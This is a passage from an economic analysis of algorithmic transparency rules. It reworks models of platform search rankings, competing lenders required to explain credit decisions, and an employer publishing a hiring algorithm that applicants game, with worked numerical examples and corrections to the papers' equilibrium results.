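When A suits 10% of buyers, the platform uses the bad-news ranking only if at least 93% of searchers understand it. If fewer do, the platform would lose more sales to searchers who don't understand it than it would gain, so it puts A first for everyone and the disclosure has no effect. When A suits 30% of buyers, the platform gains from the good-news ranking if at least about 28% of searchers understand it. Searchers who ignore the disclosure also benefit, because B now comes first for some of the people A does not suit.

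In this example, disclosure does harm only if almost all searchers understand the ranking, but it can help even when fewer do. An understanding rate of 93% looks out of reach, given that disclosure did little for participants' understanding in the OECD's experiment with price notices. The threshold is lower in markets where shoppers learn less by looking at a product. If inspection reveals A's fit with probability 0.4, the platform uses the bad-news ranking once about 61% of searchers understand it.

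According to Freshfields, very large platforms must also offer users recommendations that do not rely on profiling, give regulators and vetted researchers access to data, and have an outside firm audit them every year. A ranking without profiling could not depend on whether A suits the buyer, so in the model it would always put A first. Shoppers could use this option to avoid a bad-news ranking, but would be worse off choosing it over a good-news one.

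Access to the platform's data could help researchers tell whether first place is a sign that a product suits the shopper. They could compare the platform's own predictions of fit for people who saw a product first and people who saw it lower down. If the predictions are better for the first group, first place is a good sign. Shoppers would not have to understand the algorithm if a researcher or auditor could tell them this.

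### Other assumptions

Boleslavsky and colleagues compare transparency with the opaque equilibrium that the platform prefers, in which it always ranks A first. When the chance that A suits buyers is below 0.4, this is the only opaque equilibrium, so the harm and the gain in the example don't depend on which equilibrium is chosen.

Above 0.4, an opaque platform may be stuck in an equilibrium where buyers treat first place as a bad sign. Suppose A suits half of all buyers. In one such equilibrium, the platform puts B first for a third of the buyers A suits and A first for everyone else. The payoffs are 0.433 for captives and 0.607 for searchers. Transparency would lead the platform to put A first for everyone, raising these payoffs to 0.500 and 0.640. The formulas imply that buyers gain from leaving any equilibrium of this kind, so the paper's comparison omits a possible benefit of transparency.

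Real shoppers choose among many more than two products. The paper adds a third product, D, which is worse than B for the buyer and also pays the platform less. The platform may still put D first, because buyers who see a worse product are easier to persuade to keep looking. If D is worth 0.5 and A suits 10% of buyers, replacing B with D in the bad-news ranking lowers a searcher's payoff from 0.431 to 0.419. In this example, the platform would do this only if D's commission were below B's by less than about 1.6% of the difference between the commissions on A and B. The paper does not analyze a full page of results, where a buyer might draw conclusions from the whole order.

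The paper holds prices fixed but lets sellers choose the commission they offer. Being the seller that the platform favours is worth more under transparency, so sellers bid more. With equal margins and A suiting 30% of buyers, the formulas give an expected commission of about 14% of the margin per sale under opacity and 25% under transparency. Sellers might pass some of this increase on to buyers through higher prices, which would reduce, and could eliminate, the gain from better-matched products.

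Finally, buyers cannot leave the platform without buying. This matters a good deal for the bad-news ranking, under which captives buy A knowing it is worth nothing to them. If captives could easily get a better product from another shop, they would go there, and the platform would lose the sales that make the design profitable. To keep them, it would have to make first place less of a bad sign. The harm to captives is therefore most plausible on a platform with few close rivals, or for purchases people have to make in a hurry.

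## Competing lenders that must explain their decisions

European platforms only have to describe their rankings in general terms, but lenders often have to explain individual decisions to the people affected. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) model two competing firms that explain their algorithms' decisions. They conclude that requiring firms to explain everything can hurt both firms and consumers, because the market may have no equilibrium or the firms may leave it. Neither reason follows from the model's equations. In the model, full explanation can still harm consumers in another way, but the loss is small and depends on which equilibrium occurs.

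### What lenders have to explain now

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It must disclose the principal reasons, which must be factors it actually considered or scored. The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. According to the regulation's text, quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a post on a website for bankers, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant missed a qualifying score.

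The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name a factor that counted, such as the age of a car, even if the link to repayment is unclear. An applicant may therefore learn which factor mattered but not what to change.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, if a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must also identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. An applicant's rights over a rental history therefore depend on how the lender obtained it. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered the score, but it must still give the specific reasons for the refusal.

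Federal law still requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, although the CFPB withdrew some of its guidance on this duty in May 2025. The withdrawn *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) stated that lenders must give reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In April 2026, the CFPB changed three parts of Regulation B, none of which concerned refusal notices, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

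From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

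In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, which began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

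Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system the right to ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include most of those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals include a delay for high-risk systems, and it is unclear how this affects applicants' use of Article 86.

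None of these laws clearly requires a lender to explain every part of a decision. Mohammadi and colleagues use a model to try to determine whether the laws should require this.

### The model

Two lenders each choose a quality, q, and a price, p. Quality may mean the accuracy of the lender's algorithm or something unrelated to the algorithm, such as how quickly the lender pays out. Quality costs βq² to provide, so β measures how expensive it is. The lender has no other costs, and explanations are free to provide.

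A borrower's gain from a loan is

V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|.

V is the basic value of a loan and is high enough that everyone borrows from one of the two lenders. θ is how much a borrower cares about quality and is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. ξ is the explanation level.

The last term is the borrower's loss from a poor explanation. A lender's method explains some decisions better than others. On a line from 0 to 1, x is the position of the decision about the borrower, and e is the position of the decisions the method explains best. The loss grows with the distance between them, |x − e|, and t is how much borrowers mind each unit of distance. If t is 1 and the distance is 0.3, a borrower loses 0.3 without an explanation, 0.15 with half an explanation, and nothing with a full one.

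A decision tree shows why a partial explanation might satisfy some people and not others. The algorithm may have refused one applicant after checking two facts and another after checking six. An explanation that covers two facts is complete for the first applicant but leaves out four of the six facts used to refuse the second.

Mohammadi and colleagues consider two extremes. If the lenders use the same method, both are at the middle of the line, where e is 1/2. If they use different methods, one is at 0 and the other at 1. For example, one lender might list the factors behind a decision while the other tells applicants what they would have to change.

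Borrowers can divide between the lenders in two ways. In a quality-dominated market, those who care most about quality go to the higher-quality lender and the rest go to the cheaper one. In an explanation-dominated market, borrowers mainly choose the lender whose explanation method suits their own decision.

The paper also compares three legal regimes. Under a mandatory rule, the regulator sets ξ and both lenders must meet it. Under an optional rule, each lender either meets the regulator's level or explains nothing. Without regulation, each chooses its own level. In each regime, the lenders then choose their qualities, see each other's choices, and set their prices.

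The examples below use β = 1, t = 1 and V = 2. Their consumer-surplus figures follow from the model's equations and do not appear in the paper.

### When both lenders explain in the same way

Suppose the law makes both lenders explain their decisions at the same level, and they use the same method. Each borrower then suffers the same loss from a poor explanation at either lender, so this loss cannot affect which one they choose. The lenders therefore compete as they would if neither explained its decisions.

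If their quality were also the same, every borrower would go to the cheaper lender, and competition would push prices down to zero. To avoid this, one lender offers quality that is higher by d. A borrower is indifferent between the two when θ × d equals the difference in price. Each lender is charging its best price given the other's only when the better lender charges 2d/3 and the other charges d/3. Two-thirds of borrowers then choose the better lender.

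The better lender earns 4d/9 before paying for quality, and the other earns d/9, where d is the difference in their quality. The other lender earns more when d is larger, so it keeps its own quality at zero. The better lender then chooses its quality q to maximise 4q/9 − βq², which gives q = 2/(9β). In the example, q is 0.222, the better lender charges 0.148, and the other charges 0.074.

None of these figures depends on ξ, so a fuller explanation does not raise prices and borrowers keep all the benefit. Their average distance from the middle of the line is 1/4, and consumer surplus is V − 2/(81β) − t(1 − ξ)/4, which is highest at full explanation.

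Mohammadi and colleagues instead put the best mandatory level at the smaller of 1 and 4/(9βt), and say that no equilibrium exists above it. In the example, this level is 44%. If borrowers minded poor explanations twice as much, so that t were 2, it would fall to 22%. Under this formula, the regulator would therefore require less explanation when borrowers value it more.

| Mandatory level, same method | Prices | Total profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
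|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.148 and 0.074 | 0.074 | 1.725 | 1.799 |
| 44%, the paper's limit | 0.148 and 0.074 | 0.074 | 1.836 | 1.910 |
| 100% | 0.148 and 0.074 | 0.074 | 1.975 | 2.049 |

Stopping at 44% would cost borrowers 0.139 and leave profits unchanged.

The limit seems to come from the optional regime, where one lender may explain its decisions while the other does not. In that case, the borrower furthest from the middle gains tξ/2 by choosing the lender that explains. The difference in quality is worth at most 2/(9β) to any borrower. The two amounts are equal when ξ = 4/(9βt). Above that level, explanations can matter more than quality to some borrowers. Under a mandatory rule, both lenders explain equally, so this comparison does not arise.

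### When the lenders explain in different ways

Explanations affect competition when the lenders use different methods. Suppose neither lender explains anything, and a borrower's decision is at 0.2 on the line. The borrower loses 0.2 with the lender at 0 and 0.8 with the lender at 1, so the nearer lender can charge up to 0.6 more without the borrower switching. If both lenders explain at a level of 90%, the losses shrink to 0.02 and 0.08, and the nearer lender can charge only 0.06 more.

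In the explanation-dominated market, both lenders choose a quality of 1/(12β) and a price of t(1 − ξ). Each earns t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β). Consumer surplus is V + 1/(24β) − 5t(1 − ξ)/4, so borrowers gain five times as much from extra explanation as when the methods are the same. Four-fifths of that gain comes from lower prices.

| Mandatory level, different methods | Prices | Total profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
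|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.986 | 0.792 | 1.778 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.486 | 1.417 | 1.903 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.086 | 1.917 | 2.003 |
| 95%, equal quality | 0.05 | 0.036 | 1.979 | 2.015 |
| 100% | 0.148 and 0.074 | 0.074 | 1.975 | 2.049 |

When ξ is above 1 − 1/(72βt), or 98.6% in the example, the profit formula is negative. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that both lenders could leave the market, and they set total welfare to zero if that happens. They therefore recommend setting ξ just below this threshold. Even if they are right, the level they recommend for lenders with different methods is never below 97%, so their objection to full explanation applies to at most the last three percentage points.

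The lenders also have no reason to leave, because they spend money only on quality. A lender making a loss could offer zero quality and at worst break even. The outcome with two equal lenders is not an equilibrium at these levels, because at least one of them would change its quality. At full explanation, the last term in the borrower's gain disappears and the difference in method no longer matters. The lenders then divide the market by quality, as they do when they use the same method, and both make a profit.

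Setting welfare to zero on exit also creates a problem because the paper's welfare formulas leave out V. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between markets where everyone borrows, but it makes a large difference when nobody borrows. In the example market with no explanations, the formulas give total welfare of −0.222, so closing the market would look like an improvement. With V included, closing it would destroy value of 1.778.

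Full explanation can still harm borrowers. In the table, consumer surplus falls slightly as the explanation level rises from 95% to 100%. The two lenders can no longer differentiate themselves by how they explain decisions, so they do it through quality, and the average price paid rises from 0.05 to 0.123. The largest possible loss is about 0.016, when the explanation level rises from about 96% to 100%. Above 96%, two equal lenders are no longer an equilibrium, because one would gain by sharply raising its quality.

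Whether this loss occurs depends on how the lenders were competing before. At 95%, dividing the market by quality is also an equilibrium, and both lenders earn more by doing so. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that lenders choose whichever kind of market is more profitable for both. If so, the lenders would switch at about 94%, and borrowers would then lose about 0.016. Further explanation would more than make up for the loss, and borrowers would be best off at 100%.

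### Would lenders explain without being forced to?

Mohammadi and colleagues find that a mandatory rule generally gives at least as much total welfare as an optional one. The two give equal welfare when borrowers do not much mind poor explanations, or when quality costs lenders little. Suppose t is only 0.2, the lenders use the same method, and an optional rule asks for full explanation. Both lenders comply, because one that refused would lose customers to the other. Once both explain, they earn the same as if neither did. A mandate would only add the cost of enforcing it.

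When t is 1, an optional rule works poorly. If the lenders use the same method, only one explains. It attracts the borrowers whose decisions are hardest to understand without an explanation, and raises its price to 0.344. The other lender charges 0.156, and its customers avoid paying for explanations they hardly need. Both lenders earn more than they would if both explained. Consumer surplus is about 1.74, barely above the 1.725 with no explanations and well below the 1.975 under a full mandate.

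When the lenders use different methods, Mohammadi and colleagues expect the higher-quality lender to explain if the regulator's level is high enough (above about 97% in the example). Solving the model for this case instead shows that each lender prefers not to explain as long as its rival doesn't, whatever level the regulator sets. A lender that explained everything while its rival explained nothing would earn 0.445, compared with 0.493 if neither explained. The rival would have to cut its price from 1 to 0.324 to keep any customers, which would force the first lender to cut its price too.

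The same problem affects the paper's result for unregulated lenders. According to the paper, lenders in the explanation-dominated market copy each other and explain 1 − 1/(36βt) of each decision, or 97% in the example. Each would then earn 0.007, but either could earn 0.111 by explaining nothing, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. An outcome with no explanations is. A full mandate would raise consumer surplus from 0.792 to 1.975, so the case for a mandate over an optional rule is stronger in this example than the paper suggests.

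The paper also gives a simpler version in which lenders have only two possible prices and two possible qualities, and an unregulated market can do as well as a regulated one or better. Mohammadi and colleagues think this version may suit lending where interest rates are pegged across the market. If lenders cannot change their prices, a mandate cannot produce the large price cuts in the table above, and borrowers gain only from the explanations.

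The paper's ranking of total welfare in the three markets possible under a mandate also needs correcting. It puts quality-dominated lenders with different methods first at every explanation level, but by the paper's own formulas, total welfare is t(1 − ξ)/4 higher when quality-dominated lenders use the same method, and the two are equal only at full explanation. The formulas also give 1/(27β) as the value that quality adds after its cost, whereas the paper's prices and qualities imply 4/(81β). Neither correction affects the finding that total welfare rises with the explanation level within each of the three markets.

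### The published version

Three years later, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, in *Marketing Science*. In this version, the regulator maximises consumer surplus instead of total welfare, and the model includes the AI's accuracy. They still find that a full mandate can leave firms and consumers worse off. But they now favour flexible rules over both full transparency and no regulation, whereas in the earlier version mandates generally did no worse than optional rules.

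Davis describes the revised argument in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University. With two large insurers, consumers may prefer that one or both give less than a full explanation, because this encourages the insurers to offer better products. The recommended policy lets firms choose different levels of explanation.

This argument does not depend on firms leaving the market, so the errors in the 2022 version do not refute it. But it must depend on changes to the model. In the earlier version, with different methods, the average quality borrowers get rises from 0.083 when two equal lenders explain part of each decision to 0.148 when both explain everything, although the third of borrowers who use the cheaper lender get a worse product.

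### Does explaining a decision make it less accurate?

The 2022 model by Mohammadi and colleagues assumes that a lender can explain more without making its algorithm less accurate. They follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who called the supposed trade-off a myth in 2019. Rudin argued that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when data are well structured and their features have a clear meaning. Researchers disagree about this trade-off. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, start from the view that the best-performing algorithms are often the hardest to explain.

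Credit applications largely fit that description, since they consist of facts such as income, debts and missed payments. Rudin's argument is less helpful to a lender that also analyses free text or a long record of card transactions. Such a lender could keep its complex model and use separate software to explain the results, without losing accuracy. But the explanation may not match what the model did, and American lenders have to give the actual reasons.

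The example shows how much accuracy would be worth giving up for explanations. Suppose both lenders use the same method, and a mandate forces them to adopt simpler models that make every loan worth 0.05 less to the borrower. Prices do not change, because both lenders' loans lose the same value. Going from no explanation to full explanation is still worthwhile, since borrowers gain 0.25 from it and lose only 0.05. Going from 90% to 100% gives them only 0.025, so if that last step causes all of the 0.05 loss, the regulator should stop at 90%. Lost accuracy is a better reason to settle for partial explanations than the risk that lenders will leave.

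### Costs, refusals and unequal explanations

Lenders could still leave the market if explanations cost them money. Mohammadi and colleagues assume this cost is zero because good explanation software is free. But a lender also has to test the explanations, train staff to answer questions about them, and deal with disputes. At full explanation, the less profitable lender in the example earns only 0.025. If complying cost it more than that, it would leave, and the other lender could charge close to the full value of the loan. Fixed costs burden small lenders most, so a mandate could reduce competition even though explanation increases it.

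A more basic limitation is that the model's lenders never refuse anyone. Every borrower gets a loan and likes it better if it comes with a good explanation. The American notice is for people who did not get a loan, and the CFPB wrote in 2023 that it helps them improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. Someone who gets a loan as a result may gain far more than someone who only understands a decision better. Leaving out refusals therefore probably understates the benefits of explanation, although the model also leaves out applicants who use explanations to game the algorithm.

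The value of t is also unknown, and most of the results depend on it. Borrowers might pay very little for an explanation of a loan they have already received. If so, explanation methods would give lenders little power over prices, and a mandate would do little to reduce them. A regulator could estimate t by offering applicants loans that differ only in their explanations and observing how much more they would pay for the fuller explanation.

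Averages also don't show who gets the poor explanations. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a disadvantaged group whose decisions depend mostly on employment and education, while other people's depend on credit history and the purpose of the loan. A partial explanation that covers only credit history and loan purpose would serve the disadvantaged group badly, even if the lender's decisions were fair. Only full explanation treats everyone equally in this respect. Mohammadi and colleagues say this equality can't be guaranteed when βt is above 4/9, but that conclusion relies on the same missing equilibria and exits as their case against a full mandate.

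## An employer that must publish its hiring algorithm

Job applicants, unlike borrowers in the model of competing lenders, can often change the data used to judge them, and employers give this as a reason for keeping their algorithms secret. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, by Qiaochu Wang, Yan Huang, Stefanus Jasin and Param Vir Singh (*Management Science*, 2023), finds that an employer can profit from publishing its algorithm even if every applicant then games it, and that the applicants may be worse off.

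### The model

An employer pays a fixed wage and wants to hire only high-talent applicants, but it cannot observe talent, so its algorithm uses two features instead. The first is causal, such as a professional qualification, which makes a worker more productive. An applicant who earns it has therefore improved. The second is correlational, meaning that it is more common among talented people but adds nothing to their work. An applicant who adopts it to please the algorithm is only gaming it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a summary of the research, gives the example of glasses, which talented applicants might be more likely to wear.

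Suppose 100 people apply for jobs that pay a wage of 100, and half of them have high talent. A high-talent worker produces 150 and a low-talent worker produces nothing. The qualification adds 40 to either worker's output, so the employer loses money even on a low-talent worker who has it. Forty of the 50 high-talent applicants wear glasses, as do 10 of the 50 low-talent applicants. Anyone can buy glasses for almost nothing, but the qualification costs a high-talent applicant 50 and a low-talent applicant 120.

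In the opaque regime, the applicants move first. They know that the employer uses the qualification and another feature that correlates with talent, but they don't know what that other feature is, so they can only decide whether to get the qualification. The employer then looks at both features and chooses whom to hire.

In the transparent regime, the employer first reveals both features, the applicants respond, and the employer then makes its choice. In the main version of the model, the employer can depart from a hiring policy it has announced.

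Wang's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics*, contains the full model, with proofs and extensions. The figures below come from applying the model's formulas to this example.

### Why applicants invest more after publication

While the algorithm is secret, nobody gets the qualification. The employer hires the 50 people with glasses, so a high-talent applicant has an 80% chance of a job. The qualification would raise that chance to 100%, which is worth 20 but costs 50. For a low-talent applicant, it would raise the chance from 20% to 100%, which is worth 80 but costs 120. The 40 high-talent recruits produce 6,000 and the employer pays 5,000 in wages, so it makes a profit of 1,000.

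Once the employer publishes the algorithm, everyone wears glasses, so the employer can no longer use them to judge talent. An unqualified applicant produces 75 on average, which is less than the wage, so the employer stops hiring unqualified people. The qualification now raises an applicant's chance of a job from zero to 100%, so it is worth 100. The high-talent applicants are the only ones who get it. The employer hires only those 50 people, each of whom produces 190, and its profit rises to 4,500.

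The secret algorithm classified 80 of the 100 applicants correctly, and the published one classifies all 100 correctly. Publication can therefore increase accuracy even though it makes one of the two predictors useless.

This improvement leaves applicants worse off. Their combined gain, after the cost of qualifying, falls from 5,000 to 2,500. Low-talent applicants lose the ten jobs they used to get by luck. High-talent applicants are now certain of a job, but their average gain falls from 80 to 50.

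Total welfare rises from 6,000 to 7,000 because the employer now hires the ten high-talent applicants without glasses, whom the secret algorithm rejected and who would each have produced 150. The qualification itself reduces welfare by 500, since it costs each of 50 people 50 and adds only 40 to each person's output.

A more accurate correlational feature can strengthen the employer's case for publication. Suppose the qualification costs high-talent applicants 25 instead of 50. If 35 high-talent and 15 low-talent applicants wear glasses, high-talent applicants have a 70% chance of a job without the qualification. The qualification adds 30 percentage points, which are worth 30 to them, so they get it. The employer then earns 4,500 whether or not it publishes the algorithm. If 40 high-talent applicants wear glasses, the qualification is worth only 20 to them, so they don't get it, and the employer's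 profit under secrecy drops to 1,000.

### Who gains at different costs

The effect of publishing the algorithm depends mainly on how much it costs each group to get the qualification. Only these two costs vary in the table, and the arrows show the change from the opaque regime to the transparent one.

| Cost to high / low talent | Who qualifies under secrecy | Who qualifies after publication | Employer's profit | Applicants' gain | Total welfare |
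|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 120 | Nobody | High talent only | 1,000 → 4,500 | 5,000 → 2,500 | 6,000 → 7,000 |
| 50 / 90 | Nobody | Everyone | 1,000 → 1,500 | 5,000 → 3,000 | 6,000 → 4,500 |
| 40 / 60 | High talent and some low talent | Everyone | 3,375 → 1,500 | 2,500 → 5,000 | 5,875 → 6,500 |
| 10 / 15 | Everyone | Everyone | 3,000 → 1,500 | 3,750 → 8,750 | 6,750 → 10,250 |
| 10 / 120 | High talent only | High talent only | 4,500, no change | 4,500, no change | 9,000, no change |
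| 110 / 130 | Nobody | Nobody | 1,000 → 0 | 5,000 → 0 | 6,000 → 0 |

Publishing the algorithm helps the employer and hurts applicants if the qualification costs high-talent applicants between 20 and 100 and low-talent applicants 100 or more. If it costs low-talent applicants between 80 and 100, they also get it after publication. Applicants still lose, but the employer gains only if the qualification adds more than 35 to each worker's output. If it added 30, profit would fall from 1,000 to 500 and both sides would lose.

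Publishing the algorithm hurts the employer and helps applicants if the qualification costs low-talent applicants less than 80, or up to 100 if high-talent applicants can get it for less than 20. Publication changes nothing if the qualification costs high-talent applicants less than 20 and low-talent applicants more than 100. If it costs everyone more than 100, nobody ever gets it. Publication then makes the glasses useless and nothing replaces them, so the employer stops hiring and both sides lose.

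The employer and the applicants usually disagree about publication because secrecy lets talented applicants rely on a feature that costs them nothing. When the qualification is fairly expensive, publication forces them to pay for it to prove their talent, and the employer gets better workers for the same wage. When the qualification is cheap, low-talent applicants can afford it too, so the employer can't tell the groups apart and hires everyone. This is good for applicants, but the employer pays 50 of them more than they produce.

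Wang also reports a range of costs at which both sides gain, including the pair 40 and 60 if the qualification adds enough to output. This result does not follow from the model. It depends on the assumption that under secrecy the employer hires everyone with the qualification and low-talent applicants still choose not to get it. But a low-talent applicant who got it would receive the wage minus the cost, the same as after publication, so anyone who would accept that after publication would also accept it under secrecy. At these costs, some low-talent applicants therefore qualify under secrecy, as in the table, and publication hurts the employer. With this correction, there are no costs at which both sides gain.

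Whether applicants lose also depends on which equilibrium occurs under secrecy. At costs of 50 and 120, there is another equilibrium in which the employer expects talented people to have the qualification and rejects anyone without it. High-talent applicants get it whether or not the algorithm is secret, so publication has no effect. At costs of 50 and 90, there is an equilibrium in which all high-talent and some low-talent applicants qualify under secrecy. The employer earns 3,375 and applicants gain 2,375, so publication would hurt the employer and help applicants, the reverse of the result in the table.

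Wang chooses the equilibrium that is best for both groups of applicants. That choice may suit a new occupation with no settled expectations about credentials. In a profession where employers already expect a degree, an equilibrium with more qualified applicants seems at least as likely, and disclosure then harms applicants less or not at all.

### What an employer's resistance shows

A manager who expects applicants' qualifications to stay the same will overestimate the danger of publication. With costs of 50 and 120, this manager would predict that everyone will put on glasses, nobody will be worth hiring and the profit of 1,000 will disappear. In fact, profit would rise to 4,500. Wang and colleagues conclude that firms should not always regard gaming as bad for them, since publication can push applicants to invest in features that matter more. An employer's resistance to a mandate therefore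 does not prove that the mandate would hurt it.

An employer that understood these effects would publish its algorithm voluntarily whenever doing so raised its profit. A mandate would then change the behaviour only of employers that lose from publication, and their applicants usually gain. A mandate would help employers and hurt applicants mainly when employers had kept their algorithms secret by mistake, not realising that publication would raise their profit.

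A regulator could get some idea of the likely effect of publication by checking beforehand which applicants have the qualification. Wang suggests that managers use past hiring records similarly, to work out which of the model's cases applies to them. If hardly any applicants have the qualification, applicants lose from publication in every such case in the table. If many low-talent applicants already have it, publication helps applicants. But a regulator would need to know how well people performed after the employer hired them, and would have no such record for those it rejected.

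### Goodhart's law and using less data

The worry that publishing an algorithm will ruin a good predictor is an application of economist Charles Goodhart's law. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart originally stated in 1975 that any statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control.

Glasses are an extreme case because everyone can fake them equally easily, which leaves them with no predictive value. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study the more common case in which gaming reduces a measure's predictive value without eliminating it. In their model, each applicant has a true quality and an ability to game. The employer sees a score equal to the true quality plus some gaming, and the amount of gaming is proportional to the applicant's ability to game and to the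 weight the employer puts on the score. If everyone gamed by the same amount, the employer could subtract it. The score becomes less informative because some applicants game more than others, so a high score may indicate either a good applicant or a skilled gamer.

Suppose applicants differ as much in their ability to game the score as in their true quality, and the two are unrelated. An employer that sets its rule from data collected before anyone had a reason to game the score will give it a weight of 1. Once applicants respond to the rule, the formulas imply that the employer's average squared error is as large as if it had ignored the score and treated everyone as average.

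The employer might then collect new data, reduce the weight, see how applicants respond and adjust the weight again. This process can settle at a weight of about 0.68, which is the best weight for the data it produces. The error is then 32% of what it would be without the score. But the employer can do better by committing to a weight of about 0.59. Applicants then game the score less, which makes it more informative, and the error falls to 29%. Once the employer has the scores, however, it will regret the commitment, because the best weight for these more informative scores would be 0.74.

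Applicants in this example also gain on average from the lower weight, because they spend about a quarter less on gaming while the average assessment stays the same. The two sides' interests are therefore less opposed than in the hiring model, partly because Frankel and Kartik assume that manipulation never makes anyone more productive. They compare two rules that applicants can see in advance, so their result supports restraint in using data but does not directly support or oppose secrecy.

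Reducing the weight on glasses would do little good, because people would wear them for even a small advantage. In the hiring model, the employer gains from losing the correlational feature because applicants then compete harder on the causal one. Wang points out that this can happen even if nobody games the algorithm any less.

### A published rule that binds the employer

In the hiring model so far, the employer reveals which features it uses but can still hire whomever it wants. Wang also considers an employer that publishes its exact hiring policy and must follow it.

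If qualifying costs high-talent applicants 40 and low-talent applicants 60, the employer would announce that it will hire 60% of qualified applicants at random and nobody else. The qualification is then worth 60, so high-talent applicants still gain 20 by getting it, but low-talent applicants no longer gain anything. The employer hires 30 people, all high-talent. It would then like to hire the other 20 qualified applicants, each of whom would add 90 to its profit, but low-talent applicants would have qualified too if they had expected this.

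| Cost to high / low talent | | Secret | Features published | Binding policy published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 90 | Employer's profit | 1,000 | 1,500 | 4,050 |
| | Applicants' gain | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 / 60 | Employer's profit | 3,375 | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| | Applicants' gain | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

At costs of 40 and 60, a law that made the employer name the features it uses would double what applicants gain. A law that also made it publish a detailed policy and stick to it would reduce their gain from 2,500 to 1,000, and the employer would also earn less than under secrecy. More disclosure can therefore harm the people affected even where some disclosure helps them. A real employer might find it hard to defend rejecting qualified people at random, but it could get much the same effect by announcing a limited number of places.

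### A fixed wage and a single employer

The main model fixes the wage at 100 under both secrecy and publication, so applicants who invest more gain only a better chance of a job. Wang finds that the employer would still prefer publication if it could cut the wage. If the wage can fall to 75, about as low as the assumptions allow under secrecy, and costs are 50 and 120, the employer earns 2,250 under secrecy and 5,750 after publication. Applicants gain 3,750 under secrecy and 1,250 after publication, so publication still leaves them 2,500 worse off.

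Competition for workers could also raise wages, but Wang and colleagues do not model it. A rough calculation with the same costs suggests that competition would not necessarily protect applicants. Suppose each employer pays everyone it hires the same wage, and competition raises that wage until employers break even. Under secrecy, the 50 people with glasses produce 6,000 in total, so the wage rises to 120 and applicants gain 6,000.

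After publication, the wage of 120 just covers low-talent applicants' costs of qualifying, so they gain nothing. About 44 of them still qualify, which reduces the average output of qualified workers to 120. High-talent applicants each keep 70 after paying for the qualification, or 3,500 in total. Employers break even with or without publication, so nobody benefits from it. The results could differ under other forms of competition, particularly if employers can make offers before applicants decide whether to qualify.

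A bank that deliberately underuses credit data competes at a disadvantage against banks that use the data fully, so a competitive market would tend to settle at the weight of 0.68 in the example. Frankel and Kartik see this as a possible reason for government intervention.

Other employers could also make the qualification a better investment. In the model, an applicant pays for it to get one job, but a real qualification can support many applications over a career. This lowers its effective cost per job and makes applicants more likely to gain from publication. Glasses, by contrast, help only with employers whose algorithms reward them.

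The gains to applicants in the table also depend heavily on the employer having a job for everyone worth hiring. At costs of 10 and 15, it hires 50 people under secrecy and all 100 after publication. If it had only 50 jobs, it would have to choose at random among 100 equally qualified people after publication. Applicants as a group would gain 3,750, the same as under secrecy, because publication would only move 15 jobs from high-talent to low-talent applicants. The employer's profit would fall from 3,000 to 750. The case for a mandate is therefore weaker than the table suggests when the number of vacancies is fixed, unless the regulator cares more about who gets the jobs than about applicants' total gain.

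### When applicants do not know what counts

Applicants in the model already know about the causal feature, so they learn only how to game the algorithm when it is published. That assumption is reasonable for a university degree, but less so for a particular programming language or safety certificate, which an applicant might acquire only after learning that it counts.

Suppose applicants do not know that the qualification counts, so nobody gets it while the algorithm is secret. With costs of 10 and 15, and enough jobs for everyone, publication raises the employer's profit from 1,000 to 1,500 and applicants' gain from 5,000 to 8,750. Both sides benefit, which was impossible when applicants already knew about the qualification. With costs of 10 and 120, the employer's profit rises from 1,000 to 4,500, while applicants' gain falls only from 5,000 to 4,500. High-talent applicants gain 500 in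 total, and low-talent applicants lose the 1,000 they gained under the secret algorithm.

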